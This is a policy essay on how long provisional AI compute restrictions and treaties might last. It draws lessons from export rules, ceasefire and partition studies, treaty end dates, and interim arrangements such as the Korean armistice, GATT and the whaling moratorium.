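A series of two-month terms can deter cheating better than a single firm one-year term, but only if both sides are very confident that the series will continue. Governments can build that confidence by renewing early and making the renewal binding immediately. Renewing only on the last day weakens it.

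Short terms also discourage spending on compliance. In the first section's example, Arden would have to spend $200 million to return 400,000 chips to training. That is about $8 million a month over a 24-month treaty, but $100 million a month over two months. With the shorter term, Arden would have good reason to leave the chips as they were and wait for news. Exporters face a smaller version of this problem with the Affiliates Rule. Lawyers advise them to prepare to investigate the owners of their foreign customers, although the work may prove unnecessary.

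The truce has lasted 13 months despite its short terms. But it has been renewed only once, for a term one-sixth as long as the first, which is weak evidence of stability. The extension has preserved the deal without giving companies much reason to rely on it. A compute partition would have to be more reliable, because companies would need to rewire data centers to comply.

### A company's waiting period and a school district's moratorium

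On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). He presented the wait as an experiment.

This restriction delays the use of each new model for capabilities research, then expires automatically. If the company finished a new frontier model every three months, its capabilities researchers would be without the newest one about 15% of the time. They would still have the previous model, so their work would be delayed by much less than that. No rival has to agree to the restriction, which makes it easy to start but also lets the company drop it. Outsiders would need access to the company's usage records to confirm that researchers had complied. Comparing research speed before and after they gain access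 to a new model could still be valuable, because estimates of breakout time depend on how much each model accelerates work on the next.

In September 2026, the Los Angeles school district announced a moratorium on generative AI for all students. New York City's ban, announced the same month, covers only elementary and middle schools, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

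Unlike Anthropic in June, the Los Angeles school district already has a list of the people its rule covers. It can block services on its own accounts and computers without affecting anyone else. Students can still reach those services on their own phones, which work outside the district's network.

The next table compares the five restrictions. For the Affiliates Rule, it covers both the restriction and the suspension that followed.

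| Restriction | Who drew the line | Who checked it | How it could end | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department, by private letter | Anthropic, under threat of penalties | When the department chose; no date or condition | Approved organizations regained Mythos 5 after 14 days; the department lifted all controls after 18 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS, under President Biden | BIS, which told its staff not to enforce it | Formal repeal | Dropped two days before companies had to comply; repealed 18 months later |
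| Affiliates Rule | BIS | Exporters, who must investigate their customers' owners | Repeal; the suspension ends on a set date unless BIS extends it | Suspended after 42 days for one year, then for two more months, to 10 January 2027 |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic | By itself for each model, or when the company drops the practice | Announced on 30 November 2026; too recent to judge |
| Moratorium on student use | Los Angeles school district | The district and its schools | By decision of the district | Announced in September 2026 |

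## Statistical studies of ceasefires, partitions and expiring rules

Recent AI restrictions are few, but political scientists and economists have data on a much larger number of older arrangements that share something with a compute partition: ceasefires, countries divided after civil wars, treaties with end dates, and laws that voters narrowly passed. These cases give some idea of which features are associated with lasting longer.

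### Which ceasefires last

Like a provisional partition, a ceasefire separates two parties that distrust each other, and either can cross the line at any time. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied how long peace lasted after interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She defined peace as the absence of war, so North and South Korea count as at peace. If a war had several belligerents, she treated each pair as a separate case.

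She expected the terms of a ceasefire to matter because they can make an attack less attractive, show each side what the other is doing, and stop an accident from restarting the war. Four provisions in particular affected how long peace lasted. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent of each for compute.

| Provision | How it can help | Equivalent for compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demilitarized zone | Armies are farther apart, so a surprise attack takes longer | Removing the fast cables between racks, so a breakout takes longer |
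| Peacekeepers | Outsiders watch the line and report violations | Inspectors who stay at the data center |
| Joint commission | Both sides discuss incidents before they escalate | A standing body that investigates records that fail a check |
| Outside guarantee | Another power promises to act against a violator | A third country that hosts the chips and can seize them |

Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will end in a given period if it has lasted until then. Stronger agreements were associated with a lower risk. Fortna calls the reduction marked in *Peace Time* (2004), a book on the same question.

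The benefit of a strong agreement depends on how high the risk of collapse would be without it. An agreement that halved the yearly risk would raise the chance of lasting five years from 33% to 59% if the original risk was 20%, but only from 82% to 90% if it was 4%. Nobody knows the baseline risk for a compute treaty, so the benefit could fall anywhere in this range.

### Easy cases and hard cases

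Scholars who doubt that promises restrain states object that two governments may sign a strong agreement only when both already want peace, in which case the peace would have lasted without the agreement.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 pairs of former enemies are easy cases and 50 are hard ones. With a weak agreement, 20% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard pairs return to war within ten years.

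| What is true | Who signs strong agreements | War after a strong agreement | War after a weak agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong agreements do nothing | 40 easy pairs, 10 hard pairs | 28% | 52% |
| Strong agreements halve the risk | 10 easy pairs, 40 hard pairs | 26% | 28% |

Comparing easy pairs with easy pairs, and hard pairs with hard pairs, gives the right answer in both rows. Comparing only the two averages gives the wrong answer in both. In the first row, it makes useless agreements seem to cut the risk almost in half, and in the second, it makes agreements that halve the risk seem to make hardly any difference.

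Fortna made this kind of comparison statistically, controlling for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, the relative strength of the two sides, and other influences on the prospects for peace. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. She also found that states usually make stronger agreements when peace is hardest to keep. Her cases therefore look more like the second row than the first, so a simple comparison would probably understate the effect of agreements.

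Researchers can control only for what they can measure, and no dataset records a government's private intentions. Chiba (2015), in *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, tried to address this by estimating the strength of an agreement and the length of the peace together. The method allows for unmeasured influences on both, though it has to assume something about how those influences are related. Chiba examined peace after wars from 1914 to 2001 and also found that stronger agreements make peace more stable.

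Chiba let the effect of a ceasefire's terms vary over time because, just after a war, both sides largely agree on who would win the next one, so the terms matter little. They start to matter later, when unexpected events upset that shared view. By the same reasoning, a quiet first year would reveal little about whether a compute treaty's checks work. AI rivals might lose their shared view sooner than armies do if their chips multiply as quickly as in Gan's model.

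Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that penalties, monitoring and rewards can help, but dispute that the strength of an agreement determines how long peace lasts. The way the fighting stopped may explain it instead. A government that stops because outsiders insist may accept less than it thinks it could win, which gives it a reason to reopen the terms. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* tests this on ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001, and finds that diplomatic pressure is associated with breakdown. It argues that harsher pressure can work better because it makes negotiation more attractive compared with another war.

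Selection may also affect this result, since mediators may press hardest where peace was least likely anyway. Still, negotiators have some reason to worry about a compute treaty that one party signs mainly to satisfy its allies.

### Ceasefires in civil wars

*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) records 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts and 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. Some were verbal announcements by a single party, and others were detailed written agreements.

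The 2,202 ceasefires come from 109 conflicts, an average of about 20 each. Many did not bring a lasting peace, but a new ceasefire does not prove that the previous one failed. The parties may agree to stop fighting only for an election, a holiday or an aid delivery, and resume on the day they set. Recording every ending as a breakdown would count these as failures, so a careful analyst repeats the calculation without them. Ceasefires in the same war also share leaders, grievances and terrain, so they are not independent, and for many questions the effective sample size is closer to 109 than to 2,202.

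The parties also choose when to stop fighting. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Costs and Cover*, argue that they are more likely to accept a ceasefire when the conflict harms them more, for example when violence is intense. Intense violence often falls anyway, so comparing the months before and after a ceasefire can make it look more effective than it was. Similarly, if governments signed an AI agreement after a frightening incident and the next year was calmer, its supporters would credit the agreement, though serious incidents might be rare in most years.

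Divisions within a country can shorten a ceasefire. *Muddying the Waters* (Braithwaite and Butcher, 2023) combines data on ceasefires with data on violent and nonviolent opposition groups in African states from 1990 to 2015. Ceasefires broke down sooner when more groups had mobilized, when their ideologies differed more, and when the networks between them were denser and less centralized. Braithwaite and Butcher think such an opposition puts the government in a precarious position. A government that signs a compute treaty faces companies, agencies and legislators instead of rebels, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to examine the government's position at home as well as the treaty's terms.

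### Why studies of partition disagree

Partition separates the parties to a civil war more completely than a ceasefire does. Its advocates argue that when groups that have fought each other still live side by side, each fears attack and would gain an advantage by striking first. Separating them would remove this motive to attack. The underlying commitment problem is like the one Fearon describes, since the smaller group cannot rely on the larger one to keep protecting it.

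Three studies of largely the same wars reached conflicting conclusions. *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (Sambanis 2000) examined civil wars since 1945 and found little support for the claim that partition prevents their return. It criticized partition's advocates for relying on a handful of cases they had picked themselves. *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (Chapman and Roeder 2007) reanalyzed Sambanis's data and found that partition was more likely to preserve peace than keeping a single state, granting a region autonomy, or separating territories without international recognition. *What's in a Line?* (Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl 2009) reproduced that result exactly, then changed one decision at a time to see what it depended on.

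The findings depend heavily on what counts as a partition. Chapman and Roeder count only those that created a new, internationally recognized state. They find seven between 1945 and 2000, of which only the partition of Palestine failed. Sambanis's original data contain 21 partitions among 125 civil wars, because he also counts those that other countries do not recognize and those that occurred during a war or at its start.

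With only seven cases, reclassifying one can change the result a lot, as Croatia shows. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army. By early 1992 it had a ceasefire and international recognition. Serbs in the Krajina region then tried to secede from Croatia, and lost in 1995. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count the partition that ended the first war as a failure because a second war followed. Chapman and Roeder record no partition after the first war and a successful one after the second, although Krajina never separated. Correcting this reduces the number of successes from six out of seven to five.

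Two other decisions affect the result. Chapman and Roeder's theory concerns wars over who should have a state, but they tested it on 72 ethnic wars, of which Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think only 39 qualify. Chapman and Roeder also count a peace as failed if the conflict escalated again within two years, even if it stayed below the level of civil war, although the argument for partition is mainly about preventing a return to war.

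The next table applies each version's estimate to a hypothetical war with a 50% chance of lasting peace under a single state. The figures come from the coefficients and test statistics that Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl report, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Chance of peace with partition | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman and Roeder's original | 99% | 75% to over 99% |
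| Croatia's partition counts as a failure | 92% | 52% to over 99% |
| Only the 39 wars over statehood | 95% | 33% to over 99% |
| Only a return to civil war counts as failure | 91% | 30% to over 99% |

The central estimate stays high in every row, but the ranges get much wider. In the last two rows the ranges extend below 50%, so partition might have made war more likely. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl analyzed the 39 wars with a method better suited to so few cases, the range ran from almost certain war to almost certain peace.

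The study concludes that partition does not work in general, but describes its evidence as suggestive. That description seems right to me, because seven cases are too few to establish whether partition works.

A partition of compute would leave both governments sovereign over their own territory, so its closest match in these data is separation without international recognition. For the same hypothetical war, Chapman and Roeder's original model gives separation a 79% chance of peace, with a range from 42% to 97%. Their evidence does not clearly show that a recognized border works better than an unrecognized line either, since the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

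The length of the observation period also matters. Eritrea's secession from Ethiopia counts as a success, but the two countries fought a bloody war from 1998 to 2000, long after the two-year window had closed. Outside powers can also prevent or restart the fighting regardless of where the partition line runs, as Turkey and Greece did in Cyprus.

Researchers who count AI partitions will face the same choices. Counting only rules that were enforced would leave out the AI Diffusion Rule, which would otherwise be recorded as a failure. With five cases, that decision alone could change the conclusion.

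### How often treaties carry end dates

Handpicked examples are unreliable evidence about treaties, as they are about partitions, so Koremenos drew a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical agreement has a limited duration. Over 80% of the economic agreements have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

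Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, used a random sample of agreements from the same four fields to test the theory that fixed terms protect states against surprises. As predicted, end dates were more common when uncertainty was greater and states were more averse to risk, and less common when a limited term had greater drawbacks. AI involves much uncertainty, so an end date in a compute treaty would fit the pattern. The sample cannot show how well such a treaty would work, because it contains only agreements that states managed to reach, and most concern subjects that change more slowly than AI.

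Cooperation often continues past an agreement's end date, because many fixed-term agreements lead to another or to a series, as the coffee agreements did. A researcher who counts every treaty that disappears from an official list as a failure would therefore include a five-year agreement that ran its full term and had a successor.

End dates may also make agreements quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that, in a random sample of agreements, negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no end date and was not otherwise short-term. A government has more reason to hold out for better terms if it will have to live with them for decades. But states may choose end dates for simpler subjects, which would take less time to negotiate anyway.

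Suppose the end date explains the whole difference in negotiating time, and that a compute treaty with no end date takes 24 months to negotiate while a five-year treaty takes 12. Two five-year treaties would then take as long to negotiate as one treaty with no end date, but the limits would begin a year earlier. If the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, in line with recent sales, inspectors would start with 40% as many chips to register as they would a year later.

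### How long adopted rules last

Comparing laws that passed with laws that failed has the same problem as comparing strong and weak ceasefires, because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to survive. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying more than 800 state policies that were the subject of close referendums in the United States since 1900, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote had about as much support as one that won 49.5%, so chance largely decided which became law, and any later difference between the two groups comes mostly from whether the proposal passed.

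Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. If 30% of the narrowly rejected policies were in force after 40 years, for example, more than 70% of the narrowly approved ones would be. The gap is smaller than 100 points because legislators repeal some adopted policies and later adopt some rejected ones. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in congressional legislation, state laws and referendums in other countries.

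The effect is somewhat smaller for popular proposals, since many of them would have passed eventually. Policies that directly affected more people, or received more news coverage before the vote, also persisted less. A prominent limit on AI might therefore not last as long as the average state law.

Laws usually stay in force until someone repeals them, and this probably explains part of the persistence. The finding gives some support to critics who fear that emergency controls on AI would never end, and suggests that an end date would help prevent this.

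The study covers domestic law, where no rival power can withdraw. A rule can also be in force without being effective, as happened with the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

### Applying the averages to a compute treaty

Fortna could tell when a peace had ended because wars are easy to observe, but a party could break a compute treaty in secret. Statistics on ceasefires are therefore better evidence about whether a compute treaty would last than about whether its parties would comply.

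The balance of power between former enemies also tends to change more slowly than the stock of AI chips. The ceasefire studies give negotiators good reason to include a joint commission or an outside guarantee, but much less guidance on how often to revise a training ceiling or how soon a breakout would become possible.

Even a successful first treaty would be weak evidence of how durable compute treaties are. Suppose one analyst gives a compute treaty a 90% chance of lasting five years, another gives it 60%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If the treaty lasts, the observer should raise the probability that the first analyst is right from 50% to 60%. If it collapses, that probability falls to 20%.

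The parties could learn faster from smaller events within the agreement. A joint commission might handle dozens of failed checks, late declarations and disputed inspections within a year. If both governments recorded how long each case took to resolve and whether the explanation proved correct, they would have their own data before the first renewal.

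## Provisional settlements that became permanent

Freitas-Groff's referendum data show that rules tend to stay in force once voters adopt them, but not how an arrangement can outlast a text that describes it as temporary. Five older cases help explain this: the Korean armistice, the UN force in Cyprus, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), West Germany's constitution and the ban on commercial whaling. They were chosen because they lasted, so they can show how interim arrangements persist but not how often they do.

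### Korea: a ceasefire waiting for a peace

In the *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (USC US-China Institute, 1953), the commanders in the Korean War agreed on 27 July 1953 to a ceasefire "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved". They described its terms as "purely military in character", which left open who should govern the country. Each side withdrew two kilometers from an agreed line, and the strip between them became the demilitarized zone.

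The armistice has no end date and no exit clause. Its terms apply until both sides agree to change them or replace them with a political settlement. *Armistice Negotiations* calls it a "living document" because both sides can also add new agreements to it.

Two bodies checked compliance. The Military Armistice Commission had five officers from each side and no chairman, and settled violations by negotiation. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had one officer each from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and monitored whether either side was building up its forces. Each side could replace a worn-out tank or aircraft only with one of the same type and effectiveness, brought in through one of its five named entry points. Ten inspection teams worked at the entry points, and ten mobile teams were in reserve.

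These rules made violations hard to establish. Half of each team came from countries nominated by one side, and half from countries nominated by the other. Only a report by the whole team counted as a finding, so two of the four officers could block one. Inspectors also had to confirm that a new aircraft was no better than the one it replaced, but they had no right to examine secret designs. Their reports went to the Military Armistice Commission, which passed them to the commanders of both sides, according to Jonsson's study of the neutral commission.

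The inspections lasted about three years. The UN Command, which led the forces on the southern side, accused North Korea of bringing in new weapons and obstructing the inspection teams. It ended the inspections in the south in 1956 and announced in June 1957 that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons. The armistice required both sides to agree to any change in its terms, but the UN Command acted alone.

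The line itself held. Soldiers on both sides could watch it every day and respond to a crossing at once, but new weapons arrived at ports and railway stations far behind it. Like-for-like replacement also became harder as factories stopped making the aircraft of 1953. A compute treaty that allowed operators to replace chips only with the same model would have this problem within a few years. A limit in H100-equivalents would avoid it by letting operators install smaller numbers of newer chips.

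The Korean armistice was meant to last until a peace settlement replaced it. The commanders could only recommend that their governments hold a political conference within three months. The conference met in Geneva in 1954 and did not produce a peace treaty, according to DMZ War's *Korean War Armistice Agreement*. The Geneva talks that year also drew the temporary line in Vietnam, which lasted until North Vietnam won the war. South Korea had not signed the armistice. The UN Command's negotiators had told the other side that they could not guarantee South Korea's support, according to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*.

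The Korean armistice has lasted 73 years because any settlement would have to decide who governs the peninsula, and neither government will give up its claim. Another war would be ruinous for both, and American troops in the south make an attack riskier. Because the armistice is worded as a military agreement, each side can respect the line without accepting it as a border.

### Cyprus: three months at a time

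Fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots broke out in December 1963. The following March, *Security Council resolution 186 (1964)* recommended stationing a UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus "for a period of three months" to prevent more fighting and help restore law and order.

Unlike the Korean armistice, the UN mission in Cyprus would end if nobody acted. Each extension needed a new Security Council vote, and any of the five permanent members could have ended it with a veto. The governments that sent troops also shared the costs with Cyprus, so they too could have ended the mission by withdrawing.

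The force's commander reported to the UN Secretary-General, who kept the Council informed about the fighting. The force had no power to impose a settlement, and a UN mediator was to find one.

The Council extended the mandate for three more months in June 1964. In September, its six non-permanent members consulted the parties and tried to draft a resolution on the substance of the dispute, but they told the Council that "it proved impossible to arrive at a compromise", according to the record of the UN Security Council (1964). They proposed another three months instead, and the Council approved this unanimously. Within seven months of the first resolution, members were extending the force when they could not agree on anything else.

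The UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus did not prevent war in 1974, when Turkey invaded and took the north of the island after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The force has since patrolled the buffer zone between the two parts. The Security Council has kept renewing its mandate, and the force has now stayed about 250 times as long as its first three-month term.

At each renewal, the Council compares keeping the force with withdrawing it, and renewal is safer because withdrawal risks new fighting. Repeated renewal can prevent a permanent settlement. Suppose two hypothetical countries, Arden and Brenn, have a temporary compute treaty worth 5 to each, and having no treaty is worth 1 to each. One proposed permanent treaty is worth 10 to Arden and 3 to Brenn, and another is worth 3 to Arden and 10 to Brenn. Each country rejects the treaty that favors its rival, because 3 is less than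 5, and both vote to renew. If the temporary treaty were worth only 2 to each, each would accept even the treaty that favored its rival.

This qualifies the case for end dates in the previous section. An end date can stop an emergency rule from becoming permanent if the parties can accept its lapse. If they fear the lapse, they will keep renewing the rule, and the more useful the temporary arrangement is, the less reason they have to negotiate a permanent one. That is not a reason to make the arrangement worse, which in Cyprus would have meant more violence during the negotiations.

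### GATT: filling in for an organization that never opened

In October 1947, eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, drew up a protocol to apply the new General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade "provisionally on and after 1 January 1948". They would follow its rules on matters such as import quotas and internal taxes only as far as their existing laws allowed. Some had warned that full approval could take a long time, and negotiators wanted the tariff cuts to begin. The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* contains the protocol and its history.

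Any government could leave GATT on 60 days' written notice. Under the original Article XXIX, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, the rules of a new International Trade Organization would replace most of GATT's on the day the organization's charter took effect.

No inspectors enforced GATT. Governments complained about one another, and panels ruled on the disputes. Two rulings dealt with how long the temporary exception for existing laws could last. The Manufacturing Clause, an old US copyright law, restricted imports of printed works. In 1976, Congress set it to expire in July 1982, then extended it shortly after that date. A panel found in 1984 that trading partners had been entitled to treat the expiry date as a change of policy, and that the exception was a "one-way street", so governments could bring an old law closer to the rules but not then move it back. In 1989, another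 panel refused to interpret the exception broadly for Norway's limits on apple and pear imports, because its drafters had expected it to be needed only briefly.

A compute agreement could use the same principle. If Arden exempted 50,000 old chips from inspection and later reduced the exemption to 20,000, it could not raise the figure again. Temporary exceptions would then tend to shrink even if the agreement stayed provisional for decades.

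The International Trade Organization never opened, because the US Congress did not approve its charter. GATT could still have entered into force in its own right once governments with 85% of the members' trade had accepted it. The WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT* lists 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990 among the years when members considered bringing it into force this way. In 1955 they agreed that a government could accept GATT permanently and keep its existing laws. By the time GATT ended, only Haiti's acceptance stood. The preface to the agreement's 1986 edition still described all members as applying GATT "provisionally".

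The provisional status had advantages that some governments wanted to keep. Brazil, for example, taxed some imported goods more heavily than domestic ones. A working party concluded in 1949 that Brazil could continue to do so as long as it applied GATT only provisionally, which gave it a reason not to accept the agreement fully.

Some temporary arrangements within GATT also lasted longer than planned. In 1960, its members gave newly independent countries two years to decide whether to join, during which both sides would keep applying the rules. Many countries asked for more time. Members granted every request and dropped the time limit in 1967. The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization, created in 1948, outlived the plan for that organization by decades. In December 1994, its executive committee approved the transfer of its staff and assets to the new World Trade Organization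 (WTO).

GATT had 128 members on 1 January 1995, when the WTO began work. Only four governments had ever withdrawn, none of them in the previous 41 years: China in 1950, Lebanon and Syria in 1951, and Liberia in 1953. According to the WTO, the government that had fled to Taiwan sent the Chinese notice, and Czechoslovakia argued that it could not act for China.

The first section found that terms that make signing easy also tend to make leaving easy. GATT's terms made it easy to leave, but it lasted 47 years, and a government that left could lose the lower tariffs that the other members gave it. A compute partition could be similarly stable if members received something valuable every month, such as access to chips. KAUST and G42 have that reason to comply, but members of a treaty that only imposed limits would have much less to lose by leaving.

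### West Germany: an interim constitution

In 1948, the Western occupying powers asked the premiers of the West German states to arrange for a constitution. According to *German Basic Law*, the premiers feared that a constitution for a new state would deepen the division between east and west. They therefore called the document a "Basic Law". The preamble says that it gives political life a new order "for a transitional period" and that its framers also acted for the Germans "to whom participation was denied". The original text is in CVCE's *The Basic Law of the FRG (23 May 1949)* (1949).

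Under Article 23, the Basic Law applied "for the time being" to the western states and Greater Berlin, and other parts of Germany could join later. Under Article 146, it would become invalid when a constitution that the German people had freely adopted came into force. Neither article had a deadline.

Two thirds of the state parliaments had to approve West Germany's Basic Law in 1949. Eleven voted, and only Bavaria's rejected it. The Federal Constitutional Court then enforced it against governments and legislators. Citizens, states and opposition parties could all bring cases, so enforcement did not depend on anyone's view of reunification.

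West Germans hoped to replace the Basic Law one day with a constitution for the whole country, as German History in Documents and Images' *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany (1949/ Amendments 1956)* (1949) explains. In 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, the two German states could have written a new constitution together under Article 146 of the Basic Law, or East Germany could have joined West Germany under Article 23. The East German parliament chose to join, and on 3 October the Basic Law became the constitution of all Germany.

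Joining was much quicker. East Germany's economy was collapsing, its people were moving west, and nobody knew how long the Soviet Union would allow unification. A new constitution would have reopened questions settled by the Basic Law, which had served West Germans well for 41 years. President Richard von Weizsäcker presented unity itself as fulfilling "the mandate of our constitution". His speech is published with the amended text in Fordham University's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949).

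Some Germans objected that the people had never voted on the constitution, in either 1949 or 1990. The objection has some merit, since Article 146 required a free decision by the people. A version of that article remains in force, so Germans can still replace the Basic Law.

Article 23 made a replacement unnecessary because the interim text could expand to cover everyone. A compute agreement between the United States and China that let other countries join on the original terms could likewise become the global agreement without another negotiation. Countries that had no part in writing it might resent this, as some East Germans did.

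### Whaling: a review that did not lift the ban

In 1972, a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the International Whaling Commission declined to adopt it. In 1982, the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with five abstentions, according to WWF (2007). This ban, known as the moratorium, had no end date. If the Commission had adopted the ten-year halt in 1972, it would have expired in 1982 unless members renewed it.

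The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* commits the Commission to keeping the ban "under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990, the Commission was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch ..." (full wording quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010).

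This wording required a review but did not say what would happen if members disagreed about the results. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, and members are roughly evenly split between supporters and opponents of whaling, according to Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission*. The ban would have failed in 1982 if two supporters had voted against it. If all 89 current members voted, lifting it would take 67 votes, so 23 could block it.

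Governments supervise their own whalers and report the catches, which leaves room for fraud. According to WWF, the Soviet Union falsified its figures on a massive scale. In 1994 the International Whaling Commission approved a new method, developed by its scientists, for setting safe catch limits. But it never put the method into its binding rules, according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013). The method was part of a larger scheme that also needed rules for supervising any renewed whaling.

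Later attempts to relax the ban also failed. The Commission repeatedly refused an interim quota of 50 minke whales for Japanese coastal villages (International Whaling Commission, 2000). In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer necessary", according to *Another close call whaling moratorium*. The resolution had no effect, because changing the catch limits would have required 49 of the 65 votes. In 2010, negotiators proposed a ten-year interim deal in which the Commission would accept some whaling in exchange for smaller catches, but members did not agree.

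The latest attempt came at a meeting in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, describes a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada, which was not among its sponsors, withdrew it on the last day. Opponents of whaling also failed to create a sanctuary in the South Atlantic, falling four votes short of the three-quarters majority they needed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

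Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the ban. Norway's formal objection exempted it from the rule, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s and hunted under scientific research permits until it left the convention in 2019, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*.

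These exceptions helped the ban survive, since the countries that cared most about whaling did not need to overturn it. They also let whalers kill more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, or about 1,100 a year, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) by the campaign group EIA. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that commercial whaling killed nearly 3 million in the 20th century, or almost 30,000 a year. Catches had fallen before the ban as whales became scarce, so the ban does not explain the whole difference.

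The arguments for the ban have also changed. The 1982 text was about whale stocks, but many governments now oppose commercial whaling on principle. Britain's minister for oceans calls it "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, an objection that would remain however many whales there were. The same could happen to AI limits meant to last until safety research succeeds. By then, other people may support the limits because they protect jobs, and a successful safety test would not persuade them to lift them.

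Whaling has lost much of its support at home. Japanese people ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat roughly 5,000. Iceland held no hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because demand was weak, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Hunting resumed in 2026, and whalers had killed 80 fin whales by mid-October. But the government plans a bill for next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in Icelandic waters.

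### How temporary rules outlast their purpose

The five arrangements had very different rules for ending, yet all of them lasted for decades.

| Arrangement | If nobody acted | What a replacement or change required | Time in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean armistice | It continued | Agreement between the two sides | 73 years so far |
| UN force in Cyprus | It ended after each term | A settlement between the two communities, with outside powers involved | 62 years so far |
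| GATT | It continued, but any member could leave | Enough governments ratifying a new charter, or members with 85% of trade accepting GATT itself | 47 years |
| Basic Law | It continued | A new constitution that the German people freely adopted | 77 years so far |
| Whaling moratorium | It continued | Three quarters of the votes | 40 years so far |

The promised replacement is usually harder to negotiate than the interim deal, because it has to answer the divisive question that governments postponed. The Korean commanders could agree on a line because they left the question of government to others. Finke's proposal for AI postpones the conditions for lifting the limits, so a new organization would have to settle the hardest part within five years. Research during that time might help, as it did when whaling scientists agreed on a method for setting catch limits, though that method did not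 resolve the political disagreement.

People also come to depend on the temporary rule. GATT had staff and panels, and some governments benefited from its exceptions. West German courts and parties built their work around the Basic Law, and conservation groups and government departments now defend the whaling ban. Under a compute treaty, inspectors and companies that sell monitoring equipment would both depend on the limits, and so would have reason to want them to continue.

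Rules for changing the terms can preserve an arrangement that nobody considers ideal. Suppose two countries, Arden and Brenn, have a temporary rule that reserves 40% of chips for inference, and both must agree to any change. Arden would prefer 30% and Brenn 50%, so any change would make one of them worse off, and the rule stays. Years later, new technology leads Arden to prefer 20% and Brenn 39%. Both now want a lower figure, but they can reduce it only to 38%, because Brenn would refuse anything further from 39% than the current 40%. If more countries had a veto, any one that was satisfied with 40% could block even that change.

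Rivals can also accept a line more easily if doing so does not weaken their claims. Lawyers call such terms "without prejudice". The purely military wording of the Korean armistice worked this way, as did the premiers' refusal to call the Basic Law a constitution. Similarly, when India questioned Portugal's description of its colonies as overseas provinces in 1961, GATT's executive secretary replied that the members were dealing only with trade and took no position on the territories' legal status. GATT could also admit a territory that controlled its own trade, which is how Hong Kong joined in 1986 while still a British colony.

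This approach could help with two problems in a compute agreement. A register of chips would have to include those in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, but China would reject any text that treated Taiwan as a state. To avoid this, governments could list chips by customs territory, the term under which Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002. Owners of smuggled chips could also declare them without admitting how they got them, though few would do so unless the United States promised not to use the declarations in prosecutions.

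Such wording makes an interim arrangement easier to accept, but it also lets each side keep its full claim for the final negotiation. Korean and Cypriot leaders can respect the ceasefire lines for decades without preparing their citizens for a compromise.

### When permanence was welcome

One way to judge a lasting interim arrangement is by whether the parties chose to keep it when they had another option. GATT's members chose to keep theirs, copying most of it into the treaties that founded the WTO and removing the clauses on provisional application, as the WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) sets out. The old version ended a year after the WTO began, which gave governments time to move from one to the other. East Germany's parliament chose to come under the Basic Law in 1990, although East Germans did not vote on the text.

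The parties in Korea and Cyprus have never accepted their lines as final. Both lines have helped prevent another full-scale war, but they have also separated families and kept armies facing each other for decades. Once the immediate danger had fallen, the parties had less reason to resolve their disputes.

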